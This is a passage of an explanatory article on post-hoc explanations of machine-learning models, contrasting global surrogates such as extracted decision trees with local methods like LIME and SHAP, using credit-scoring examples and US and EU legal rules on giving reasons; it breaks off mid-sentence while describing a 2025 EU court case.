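# Global coherence and local faithfulness in post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models

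## Post-hoc explanations and the two things asked of them

A post-hoc explanation describes a machine-learning model after training, without changing the model. Such explanations exist because many useful models are too complex to understand directly. For example, a neural network that scores loan applications may combine dozens of facts about an applicant using many thousands of learned numbers. Those numbers would be useless to the applicant, so the lender provides a shorter account fitted to the model's behaviour. The trained model being described is called the explained model, written f. It takes an input x, such as an applicant's file, and returns an output f(x), such as a score or a decision.

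In the United States, a creditor that refuses an application must state its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of this rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as a legal requirement that the explanation match the model.

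Two forms of post-hoc explanation matter most here. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a straight line or a small decision tree, fitted to the outputs of f. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number showing how much it contributed to an output, such as minus 30 points for existing debt and plus 12 for income. The two best-known tools are LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one input, and SHAP, which divides a score among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

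Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision and should hold for the input behind it and for similar inputs ("we refused you because your debt is high for your income"). A global explanation should hold for every input the model will receive ("this model penalises debt and rewards income").

People want each post-hoc explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches the model. They also want the explanations to be coherent, meaning that they fit together, because anyone who has heard the reason for one refusal will apply it to the next case.

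### Faithfulness over a set of inputs

For a surrogate g, the plainest measure of faithfulness is an average. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define it over N inputs as

(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ))

where L compares the two outputs. With scores, L can be the squared difference, so that zero is perfect. With yes-or-no decisions it can be 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and the average is then the share of cases on which surrogate and model agree.

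The formula does not include whether the applicant would in fact have repaid, so an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that several had high fidelity but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

The formula also leaves open which inputs go into the average, and local and global explanations differ only in that choice. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) write the error as L(T, f, A), for a simple model T and a region A of the input space. A simple T with low error is a local explanation if A is a ball of radius r around one applicant, and a global one if A is the whole region in which the lender will use the model.

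Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, tested how the size of the neighbourhood around a point affects its explanation. They trained a neural network on a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents, picked one point to explain, drew 2,000 random points from a circle around it, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's predictions for those points. They then repeated this with circles of other sizes. As the circle grew, the classifier agreed with the network less often, and the coefficient on one of the two features changed from negative to positive. In lending, the same applicant could learn that a feature counted against her or in her favour, depending on the radius the analyst chose.

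According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), when the neighbourhood is too wide, features that matter across the whole data set obscure those that matter only near the case being explained. Readers usually cannot tell that this has happened. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that the region where a local linear model is accurate is sometimes not stated, so it is unclear whether the explanation applies to anyone else.

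Feature attributions need other tests, since a list of contributions does not by itself predict an output. One test changes the input and checks whether the attributions predict the change in score. Another keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether the prediction stays about the same, and a third deletes those features and checks whether it changes substantially. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The choice of test matters in their lending example, where a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A Shapley division gives the interacting factors 2 points each, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting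 either interacting factor alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The notice faithfully reflects the division of responsibility, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix or check for errors.

### Coverage, complexity and stability

Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. An explanation of one applicant's near neighbours may cover a fraction of a percent of the lender's customers, while a global explanation covers them all. Poyiadzi and colleagues consider high coverage an advantage, other things equal, because readers can apply a broad explanation to new cases, and they doubt that a perfect explanation of a tiny region would be of much use. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) counts only the test cases on which the local fit is acceptable, so by that measure a global explanation may cover only some of the customers.

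Complexity is how much the reader must take in. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define it as mental effort, but they concede that the formulas in use measure size, such as the number of rules or non-zero weights. Without a limit on complexity there would be no problem to solve, since f is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. When Poyiadzi and colleagues let decision trees grow without a size limit, the trees tracked the network well at every radius, but they were bigger when the radius was bigger.

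Stability means that similar inputs, or repeated runs on the same input, receive similar explanations. For similar inputs, Subhash and colleagues record one common measure, which is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input x. A global explanation trivially scores perfectly on this measure because it does not depend on x. Repeated runs on the same input can also produce different explanations, because many tools rely on random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports a credit case in which two runs of the same SHAP procedure gave substantially different explanations, even though the model was highly confident in its adverse prediction.

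An explanation's stability and faithfulness cannot be inferred from each other, so an unstable explanation is not necessarily unfaithful. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's attributions changed across conditions while the fit of its local surrogate stayed essentially constant, so a check on fit would have missed the change. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?* that a model's behaviour may itself change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change with it.

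### Coherence between one explanation and the next

Stability compares explanations with each other, while coherence also takes into account the model's later decisions. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) provides a notation for coherence. An earlier input X received the decision d_X and the explanation e_X, and the current input Y receives d_Y and e_Y. The notation e_X[Y] means the explanation for X applied to Y. If the explanation works as a rule, e_X[Y] is the decision Y would get under the rule for X.

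Suppose a lender refuses X and explains that debt above 40 percent of income leads to refusal. Y then applies with debt at 45 percent, and the lender approves the loan. The explanation given for X predicts that Y will be refused, so e_X[Y] is "refuse", but the actual decision d_Y is "approve". Dix and colleagues call this inconsistency of decisions, and their everyday example is a man who praises a Fiat 500 for being small and then says he would like a Humvee. If the lender instead refuses Y because of a short credit history, the explanation given for X predicts the right decision, but the stated reason is different. They call this inconsistency of explanations, as when the man likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small and a blue Mini because it is blue.

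Neither has to be a mistake. The man may want a small car only because parking at work is tight. Dix and colleagues add that two explanations seem to conflict only if X and Y are close enough for a fair comparison, and closeness is partly a matter of human judgement. But an apparent conflict can also come from a model that generalises poorly, or from an explanation tool that gives different answers by chance, and the applicant can't tell these cases apart.

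Wrong predictions on new cases are the easier failure to measure. Dasgupta and colleagues measure it with sufficiency, the probability that f makes the same decision for x as for another input to which the explanation of x also applies. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph as savannah, other photographs with zebras should get that label too, even if their own explanations differ. The measure compares only decisions, so a lender who refuses two similar people for unrelated reasons can still get a perfect score.

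Both kinds of coherence are distinct from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the model's reasoning. If that account is plausible but unfaithful, it may be the worst outcome, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. The field's terminology can be misleading. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a broad survey, uses "coherence" to mean agreement with the user's prior beliefs, which is plausibility, and calls faithfulness "correctness".

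### A worked example

Faithfulness and coherence can conflict even in a model with two inputs. Let x₁ be the activity on an applicant's bank account, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Let x₂ be 1 if the account was opened in the past month and 0 otherwise. Ten percent of applicants have x₂ = 1, independently of x₁. Activity is a good sign for established accounts, so their score is x₁, but a warning sign for new accounts, so their score is −x₁. The lender approves anyone with a score above zero.

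If one straight line is fitted to everybody, the slope that minimises the squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Adding x₂ to the fit does not help, because the average score is zero in both groups and x₂ therefore gets a weight of zero. Since the average of x₁² is 1/3, the error is 0.2²/3, or about 0.013, for established accounts and 1.8²/3 = 1.08 for new ones.

| Account of the model | Error, established accounts (90%) | Error, new accounts (10%) | Error overall | What the reader must hold |
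|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, slope 0.8 | 0.013 | 1.08 | 0.12 | one slope |
| Slope +1, applied to everyone | 0 | 1.33 | 0.13 | one slope |
| Slope −1, applied to everyone | 1.33 | 0 | 1.20 | one slope |
| Slope +1 if x₂ = 0, slope −1 if x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | two slopes and a condition |

The line's overall error is only 0.12, and it gets the decision right for 90 percent of applicants. But it gets essentially every decision wrong for new accounts, because its slope has the wrong sign for them. Even assigning every applicant a score of zero would give a smaller error for new accounts, 0.33. The line is an example of the problem *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes, in which a global surrogate smooths away distinct regimes.

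Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on real data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They compared the explanations' fidelity, or how closely they matched the model's predictions, across groups defined by sex or race. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was often significantly below the overall average, by up to 21 percent.

Local explanations remove the error. An established customer with x₁ = 0.5 gets the slope +1, and a new one with x₁ = 0.5 gets −1. Each slope is exact for its recipient, but the two explanations contradict each other. The first customer's explanation, applied to the second, predicts a score of 0.5 and an approval, when the actual score is −0.5 and the lender refuses. The explanation "approved because activity is above average" applies to half of all applicants and has a sufficiency of 0.9, because the lender approves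 nine in ten of them. Adding "and the account is established" raises the sufficiency to 1 but reduces the coverage from 50 percent to 45.

The single line is less coherent than it looks. It gives everyone the same explanation, so no two explanations can conflict, but that explanation still doesn't match the decisions on new accounts.

The two-part rule in the last row of the table is exact for everyone and contradicts nothing, so faithfulness and coherence do not conflict in this example if the reader will accept a longer explanation. Complexity therefore matters as well. One extra condition is easy to remember, but a real model may need hundreds, which nobody will remember.

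The lender has four options. It can give everyone one global account, short enough to remember, and accept its errors. It can explain each decision separately and accept that the explanations may conflict when people compare them. It can divide the applicants into a modest number of regions and give one account for each, as the two-part rule does. Or it can start from a local explanation and resolve apparent contradictions through dialogue as they come up.

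## The case for one global account

The lender's first option is to give every applicant the same short account of the model. Its supporters argue that a person who understands a system can predict what it will do in new cases and say what it would have done if the facts had been different. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines understanding of AI systems in terms of human abilities. An applicant can remember one account, such as "we refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 40 percent of income, unless they have banked with us for ten years", and apply it to her brother's case as well as her own. She could not do this with thousands of separate explanations.

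A single account also gives outsiders something to check. The lender can publish it, a journalist can compare it with a sample of decisions, and a court can ask why the lender refused someone who met the published conditions. A lender that explains each decision separately commits itself to much less, because the explanation it gives one customer doesn't have to hold for the next.

### Understanding the model before the decision

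The philosopher Andrés Páez argues that nobody can understand a single decision without some grasp of the whole model. His example, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), is a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, because he has no idea how the atmosphere works. Similarly, an applicant who knows only that debt caused her refusal cannot tell whether paying off half of it would be enough.

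She might find out by changing the figures on the form and seeing how the result changes, which some local tools allow. Páez thinks this gives her only a few scattered correlations. But people learn a good deal from scattered correlations. Páez later concedes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that developers can combine them into a hypothesis about the main features, though a global account does this more systematically.

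The account need not be entirely true. Páez compares it to a subway map, which distorts distances and the paths of tunnels but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase for such representations, "true enough" for a given purpose. In his view, a complex model leaves no alternative because nobody can trace its decisions to their true causes. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) disagree in *What is Interpretability?* They argue that a complete description of a network's workings still explains its output, and that length only makes the explanation harder to understand. They propose deriving a more understandable explanation from the full one, so a simplified account is useful on either view.

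### Explanation as unification

Another argument comes from the theory of scientific explanation. Carl Hempel proposed in the 1940s that explaining an event means deriving a description of it from premises that include a law of nature. Kitcher reviews the counterexamples to this proposal in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. In one, a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under that spell dissolves in water, so the derivation fits Hempel's proposal, but the spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolved.

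Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher's remedy is to judge explanations as a set instead of one at a time. In Kitcher's version, the best set derives the most facts from the fewest patterns of argument. A pattern that covers all salt makes a separate pattern for enchanted salt unnecessary.

A local explanation can cite a feature that makes no difference to the decision. For example, "Refused because debt is 45 percent of income and the applicant rents" may hold for every similar applicant even if renting is irrelevant. The mistake becomes visible only when someone also looks at homeowners, and an account that covered both groups would leave renting out.

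In *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, Zukerman (2024) applies unification to machine learning. One explanation unifies more than another if it cites the same feature values but covers more of the model's decisions. Her example starts with the local explanation that a car is acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot. It then adds that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those features.

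The argument does not extend to the other ten cars. An account unifies only the facts it derives correctly, so a global account that misdescribes a tenth of the decisions has not unified that tenth with the rest. Zukerman also lists a more demanding virtue, consilience, which requires an explanation to specify what it cannot explain.

### How to extract a surrogate tree

The usual global account is a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Analysts normally train such a tree on real outcomes, such as who repaid a loan. To build a surrogate for a neural network, the code in *ReasonX* (2026) instead trains the tree on the labels the network predicted.

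*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents a careful version of the procedure that needs only the ability to run the model f on any chosen input.

The first step is to generate inputs. The real records run out quickly. After a few questions, only a handful of people remain on each branch, and any further question would fit noise. Bastani and colleagues therefore fit a probability distribution to the real inputs and draw as many artificial inputs from it as they need. The second step is to run f on these inputs and record its outputs as labels.

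The third step is to grow the tree. It starts as a single leaf, which predicts the model's most common output. The algorithm then considers questions of the form "is feature i at most t?" and scores each one by its gain:

G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t)

Here C stands for the answers that lead to the leaf, and H measures how mixed the model's outputs are among the inputs that reach it:

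H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²), summed over the possible outputs y.

Suppose the model refuses half of all applicants, so H at the first leaf is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Suppose also that a question about debt divides the applicants into two equal groups, and the model refuses 90 percent of one and 10 percent of the other. Each group then has H = 0.5 × (1 − 0.81 − 0.01) = 0.09, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. A question that left both groups evenly mixed would have a gain of zero. The algorithm splits the leaf with the highest gain, draws fresh inputs that satisfy the conditions for each new leaf, and repeats until the tree reaches a chosen size.

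The last step is to measure faithfulness on real inputs that the algorithm has not used. For yes-or-no decisions, Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The table compares some of their results with those of CART, a standard tree-fitting method.

| Task and explained model | Model's F1 on real outcomes | Extracted tree's F1 against the model | CART tree's F1 against the model |
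|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Prostate cancer, random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges on the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. Repeated runs will therefore agree with one another given enough samples, but they may still disagree with f, since even the ideal tree of a given size may be too small to describe the model.

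They tried the method on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features of patients' records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted 31-node tree classified those with certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that they were a sign of a recent visit to a doctor, who might have recommended preventive measures. Patients who had not seen a doctor might not know they were at risk. The forest had the same pattern, so a clinic that relied on it could have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it.

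A second test used a controller that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree showed that the controller's actions depended on the cart's position, which should not matter, and that the controller treated left and right differently. In the training simulation, the pole usually fell to the left at first, so the controller might fail if the pole started differently.

### Averaged effects

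Partial dependence is a simpler kind of global account, which shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. The analyst sets that feature to a value v in all N records, leaves everything else unchanged, runs the model on the altered records and averages the results:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, the other features of record i)

Repeating this for other values of v produces a curve, and a report can print one curve for each important feature.

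The curves are easy to read, but averaging hides interactions between features. In the earlier example with 10 percent new accounts, the curve for account activity has the same slope of 0.8 as the single fitted line and is just as wrong for new accounts. If half the accounts were new, the curve would be flat and activity would seem irrelevant, even though it affects every score. The method can also create impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and include the model's outputs for them in the average.

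Other averaged measures have the same weakness. In the diabetes study, abdominal pain correlated very slightly with high risk across all patients (0.008), but negatively among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098). None of the diagnoses in the odd part of the tree was among the forest's top 40 features by overall influence. The tree revealed the pattern because it divides patients into groups before describing them.

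### Who needs an account of the whole model

Developers need a global account to find faults in a model before anyone uses it. Bastani and colleagues point out that with local explanations, developers would have to check each prediction separately. Auditors want to know whether a model relies on unlawful factors anywhere, and an explanation that shows none in one decision doesn't rule them out in others.

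Páez thinks that the people a model classifies benefit most from a global account. His example is a patient who learns from the diabetes tree that lower cholesterol and less smoking would together improve her classification. The tree describes the model, not the patient's body, so such advice needs care. According to the same tree, some patients could improve their classification by having a doctor record a nail infection.

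Regulators need whole-model accounts because they approve or investigate systems rather than single decisions. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, must prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, its main design choices, and its accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal, noted that these duties concern the system as a whole and that the proposal did not specifically require explanations of individual outputs. The final Act added a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions in Article 86.

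The documentation duty does not yet apply in December 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by taking effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A lender's scoring model falls under the earlier date. Annex IV does not require a surrogate tree, and a provider could describe the general logic in other ways. The documentation also goes to the authorities, so the duty does not by itself give the public an account they could use to challenge the lender.

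### What a single account gets wrong

The errors of a small surrogate tend to fall on difficult cases. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports that decision trees agreed with neural networks on 88 to 91 percent of cases across six data sets, even though training had encouraged the networks to behave like trees. The paper treats some disagreement as desirable because it lets the network depart from the tree on difficult examples. This makes sense for accuracy, but the explanation then fails where the network's extra complexity matters most. For example, an applicant with an unusual history is more likely than others to get an explanation that does not fit her.

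A second drawback is that the tree itself may be partly arbitrary. Páez notes that a small change in the training data can alter a split near the top of a tree, and with it everything below. Bastani and colleagues measured how much their trees varied by extracting ten from the same diabetes model and comparing them in pairs. On average, 52 percent of corresponding nodes used the same feature and threshold when each estimate was based on 2,000 samples, and 67 percent did with 20,000 samples. For an older method, the figures were 22 and 25 percent.

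Trees with different splits can make nearly the same predictions, so the differences matter less to someone who only wants to predict the model's output than to someone who reads the tree as a list of reasons. Two auditors could extract equally faithful trees from one model, and only one of the trees might mention postcode. A lender can avoid public confusion by publishing one tree and keeping to it, but it could also choose the tree that looks best.

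Finally, a tidy account may persuade people even when it is wrong. Páez admits that simplified models can give false assurance, and user studies are needed to show how often this happens. His supporting evidence is mostly about models that are interpretable by design, not descriptions of other models. He cites a checklist for bail decisions that used only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet matched the performance of random forests with 64 features on a data set of 165,000 cases. The checklist did not describe the forests, and two equally accurate models can still disagree about many defendants.

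### When a false account still gives understanding

Critics of post-hoc explanation say that these errors are unavoidable, because if a small tree matched the model perfectly, the lender could use the tree and discard the model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's charge that such explanations "must be wrong", and replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth.

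In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) considers the objection that a surrogate computes a different function from the model, that it sometimes gives different answers, and that anything with both defects probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, because scientific models have the same defects and can still provide understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules never interacted. They do, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for this. Students who learn the ideal gas law still come to understand something about gases.

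Fleisher names three ways such deliberate falsehoods, or idealisations, help. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They signal that some factors make little difference by giving them an obviously false value, such as zero interaction. And they remove real influences so that one pattern stands out.

His worked example is LIME, a local method, and only part of the argument carries over to a global tree. A small tree is simple and can make one pattern stand out, but it doesn't show what has been left out. Physicists know that molecules interact, so they don't take the zero literally. A reader who finds no mention of account age in a tree can't tell whether it makes no difference or whether the analyst left it out to save space.

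Páez doubts that surrogates are idealisations in the usual sense. Scientists make some simplifications provisionally and hope to restore the detail later, but a surrogate with all its detail restored would be the original model. They make others by removing factors that have no effect, but many surrogates can be equally accurate, so no single one isolates the factors that matter. He instead judges a surrogate by its use, and asks that it approximate the model reasonably well and that tests show users can interpret it.

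Users of the gas law also know its limits. It becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, and an engineer can check for both conditions before relying on it. Páez demands the same of surrogates: the user must know where they are reliable and where they break down. An applicant cannot tell from an overall agreement of 90 percent whether her case is among the 10 percent where the surrogate and the model disagree. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) partly addresses this problem by measuring faithfulness separately for each rule. A lender could print that figure next to the rule, much as Zukerman's example reports 70 cars out of 80.

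Readers can know the surrogate's limits if its errors fall in a recognisable group, because the lender can then add a line such as "this does not apply to accounts opened in the past month". That line is much shorter than a full account of how the model treats new customers, and it makes the surrogate comparable to the gas law. If the errors are scattered among applicants with nothing obvious in common, the lender cannot write such a line, and the idealisation defence fails for anyone who has only the published account. The lender itself can run both the tree and the model on every application, and could warn the applicants for whom the two disagree.

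The purpose of the explanation also matters. A developer can treat the tree as a source of hypotheses and test each one on the model, as Bastani and colleagues did with the nail infections, so a false lead only wastes time. A refused applicant needs the actual reason. Fleisher himself writes that a lender that blames low income for a decision based on something else fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. An account that is right about 90% of customers does not meet that standard for the other 10%.

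## The case for a separate explanation of each decision

The lender's second option is to explain each decision separately, so that a refused applicant is told why she was refused. Such an explanation has to match less of the model's behaviour than a global one does, and a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave quite simply on her file and similar ones.

As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, a decision tree can be too large to understand as a whole while each of its predictions remains easy to explain. A tree with ten levels of questions can end in 1,024 places, far too many to remember. But each applicant answers only ten questions, and those answers fully explain her result without simplifying the tree. That explanation holds for everyone who gives the same ten answers.

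A neural network has no such path, but a similar argument from calculus applies. If the score changes smoothly, a straight line approximates it near the applicant. The line's error shrinks with the square of the distance, so halving the width of the neighbourhood cuts the largest error to about a quarter. A line is therefore accurate enough in some neighbourhood, however complicated the model is elsewhere. That neighbourhood may be very small, though, and the argument fails where the score jumps. The explanation is also short only if few features matter near the applicant.

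Páez objected that someone who knows only the reason for one decision cannot say what would happen if the facts were different. He is right about large changes. But a refused applicant often wants to know about modest ones, such as paying off a credit card before she applies again, and a good local explanation covers those.

### How LIME fits a line around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any model f that the analyst can run.

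LIME begins by describing the input x in terms a reader would recognise. For an email, this description is a list x′ with a 1 for every word present. LIME then makes altered copies z′ by switching some of the ones to zero at random, turns each copy back into a real input z (the email with those words deleted), and records the model's output f(z). Each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original:

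π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The analyst chooses the width σ. A copy at distance σ counts 37 percent as much as the original, and a copy at twice that distance counts less than 2 percent.

The last stage fits a simple model g to the weighted copies. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

L measures how badly g matches the model nearby, and Ω measures how complex g is. In the usual version, g is linear and Ω is infinite if more than K features have a non-zero weight, so the explanation lists at most K features. Finding the best K exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

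Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94 percent of posts it had not seen. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. One local explanation exposed a fault in the whole model, but a developer who had picked a different post might have missed it. The researchers therefore added a procedure that selects a small, varied set of explained cases for developers to read.

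The method has limits that better settings cannot remove. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important image patches cannot explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. If the model's output bends sharply even close to x, no straight line will fit. LIME can at least measure its fit on the altered copies, and a lender could print that figure in the letter.

The 2016 paper also introduced the often-repeated claim that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". Features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only if the explanation is faithful everywhere. An explanation with a low average error, like the single line in the earlier example, can still be unfaithful near some inputs.

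### How Shapley values divide a score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treats an explanation as a problem of fair division. In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should split its winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the team, and the "winnings" are the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score, such as that of a typical applicant. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

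φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the change in the score when feature i switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, averaged over every order in which the features could switch.

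Suppose an applicant has high debt and a short credit history, and the model gives these scores:

| Features with the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 60 |
| High debt only | 40 |
| Short history only | 50 |
| Both (the real applicant) | 20 |

Switching debt first lowers the score by 20 points, and switching it after credit history lowers the score by 30, so debt's Shapley value is the average, −25. For credit history the two figures are 10 and 20, so its value is −15. Together, the two values account for the whole gap of 40 points.

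LIME can use the same four rows as its altered copies. If all four count equally, the best-fitting line (with a constant term) also has coefficients of −25 and −15. But LIME gives more weight to copies close to the real applicant. With weights of 1 for her own row, 0.1 for each row that differs in one feature and 0.01 for the baseline, the coefficients become −29.1 and −19.1. As the neighbourhood narrows further, they approach −30 and −20, matching the 30 or 20 points she would gain by correcting one problem and leaving the other. Those gains add up to 50, more than the gap, because correcting either problem also removes the extra damage the two do together.

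Neither answer is wrong, because dividing responsibility for a refusal is a different task from predicting the effect of a correction, as in Shanklin and colleagues' lending example. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights in LIME's objective produces Shapley values exactly.

Shapley's division is the only one that obeys four rules. The contributions add up to the gap, a feature that never affects the score gets zero, two features with identical effects get equal shares, and the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. Dasgupta and colleagues use the first rule to prove that SHAP has perfect "consistency", meaning that two inputs with the same explanation always get the same decision. If SHAP gives two applicants the same contributions of −25 and −15 from a baseline of 60, both must score 20, whereas two applicants with the same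 LIME explanation may get different decisions.

The guarantee seldom applies to a pair of real customers, because contributions calculated to several decimal places will rarely be identical for two people. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that nobody can verify an explanation system's faithfulness by testing it from outside unless its explanations repeat across inputs.

### What the law requires for individual decisions

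Legislators and courts have also put weight on individual reasons, although the rules differ in what a refused applicant can demand.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary interprets the duty to give "principal reasons". Its *Comment for 1002.9* does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can state "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A short list of the largest negative contributions fits this format well if it is accurate and leaves out no principal reason.

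The commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. The choice can change the notice. In this invented example the pass mark is 70:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
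|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 33 | 24 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Total | 45 | 78 | 72 |

Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfalls are in income (15 points) and debt (10). Compared with those who just passed, her largest shortfalls are in credit history (14 points) and debt (7). A notice with two reasons would list income and debt under the first method, and credit history and debt under the second. Either notice would be acceptable. For a scorecard like this, which adds up points, the two sets of shortfalls equal the Shapley values for two baselines, with the sign reversed.

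A lender that uses a neural network needs a method such as SHAP to produce comparable figures, because the network does not assign separate points to each factor. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. This similarity is hard to check when factors interact, because the model then has no separate score for each factor to compare with.

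The CFPB's guidance on complex models has changed twice recently. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) summarises a circular saying that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they used complex algorithms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) describes a second circular, which warned that the standard checklist of reasons was often inadequate. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give specific reasons survived because it comes from the regulation. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new circular, issued on 5 May 2026, again makes lenders responsible for specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning.

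European data protection law requires more explanation of how the decision was made. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian woman, CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, even though the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

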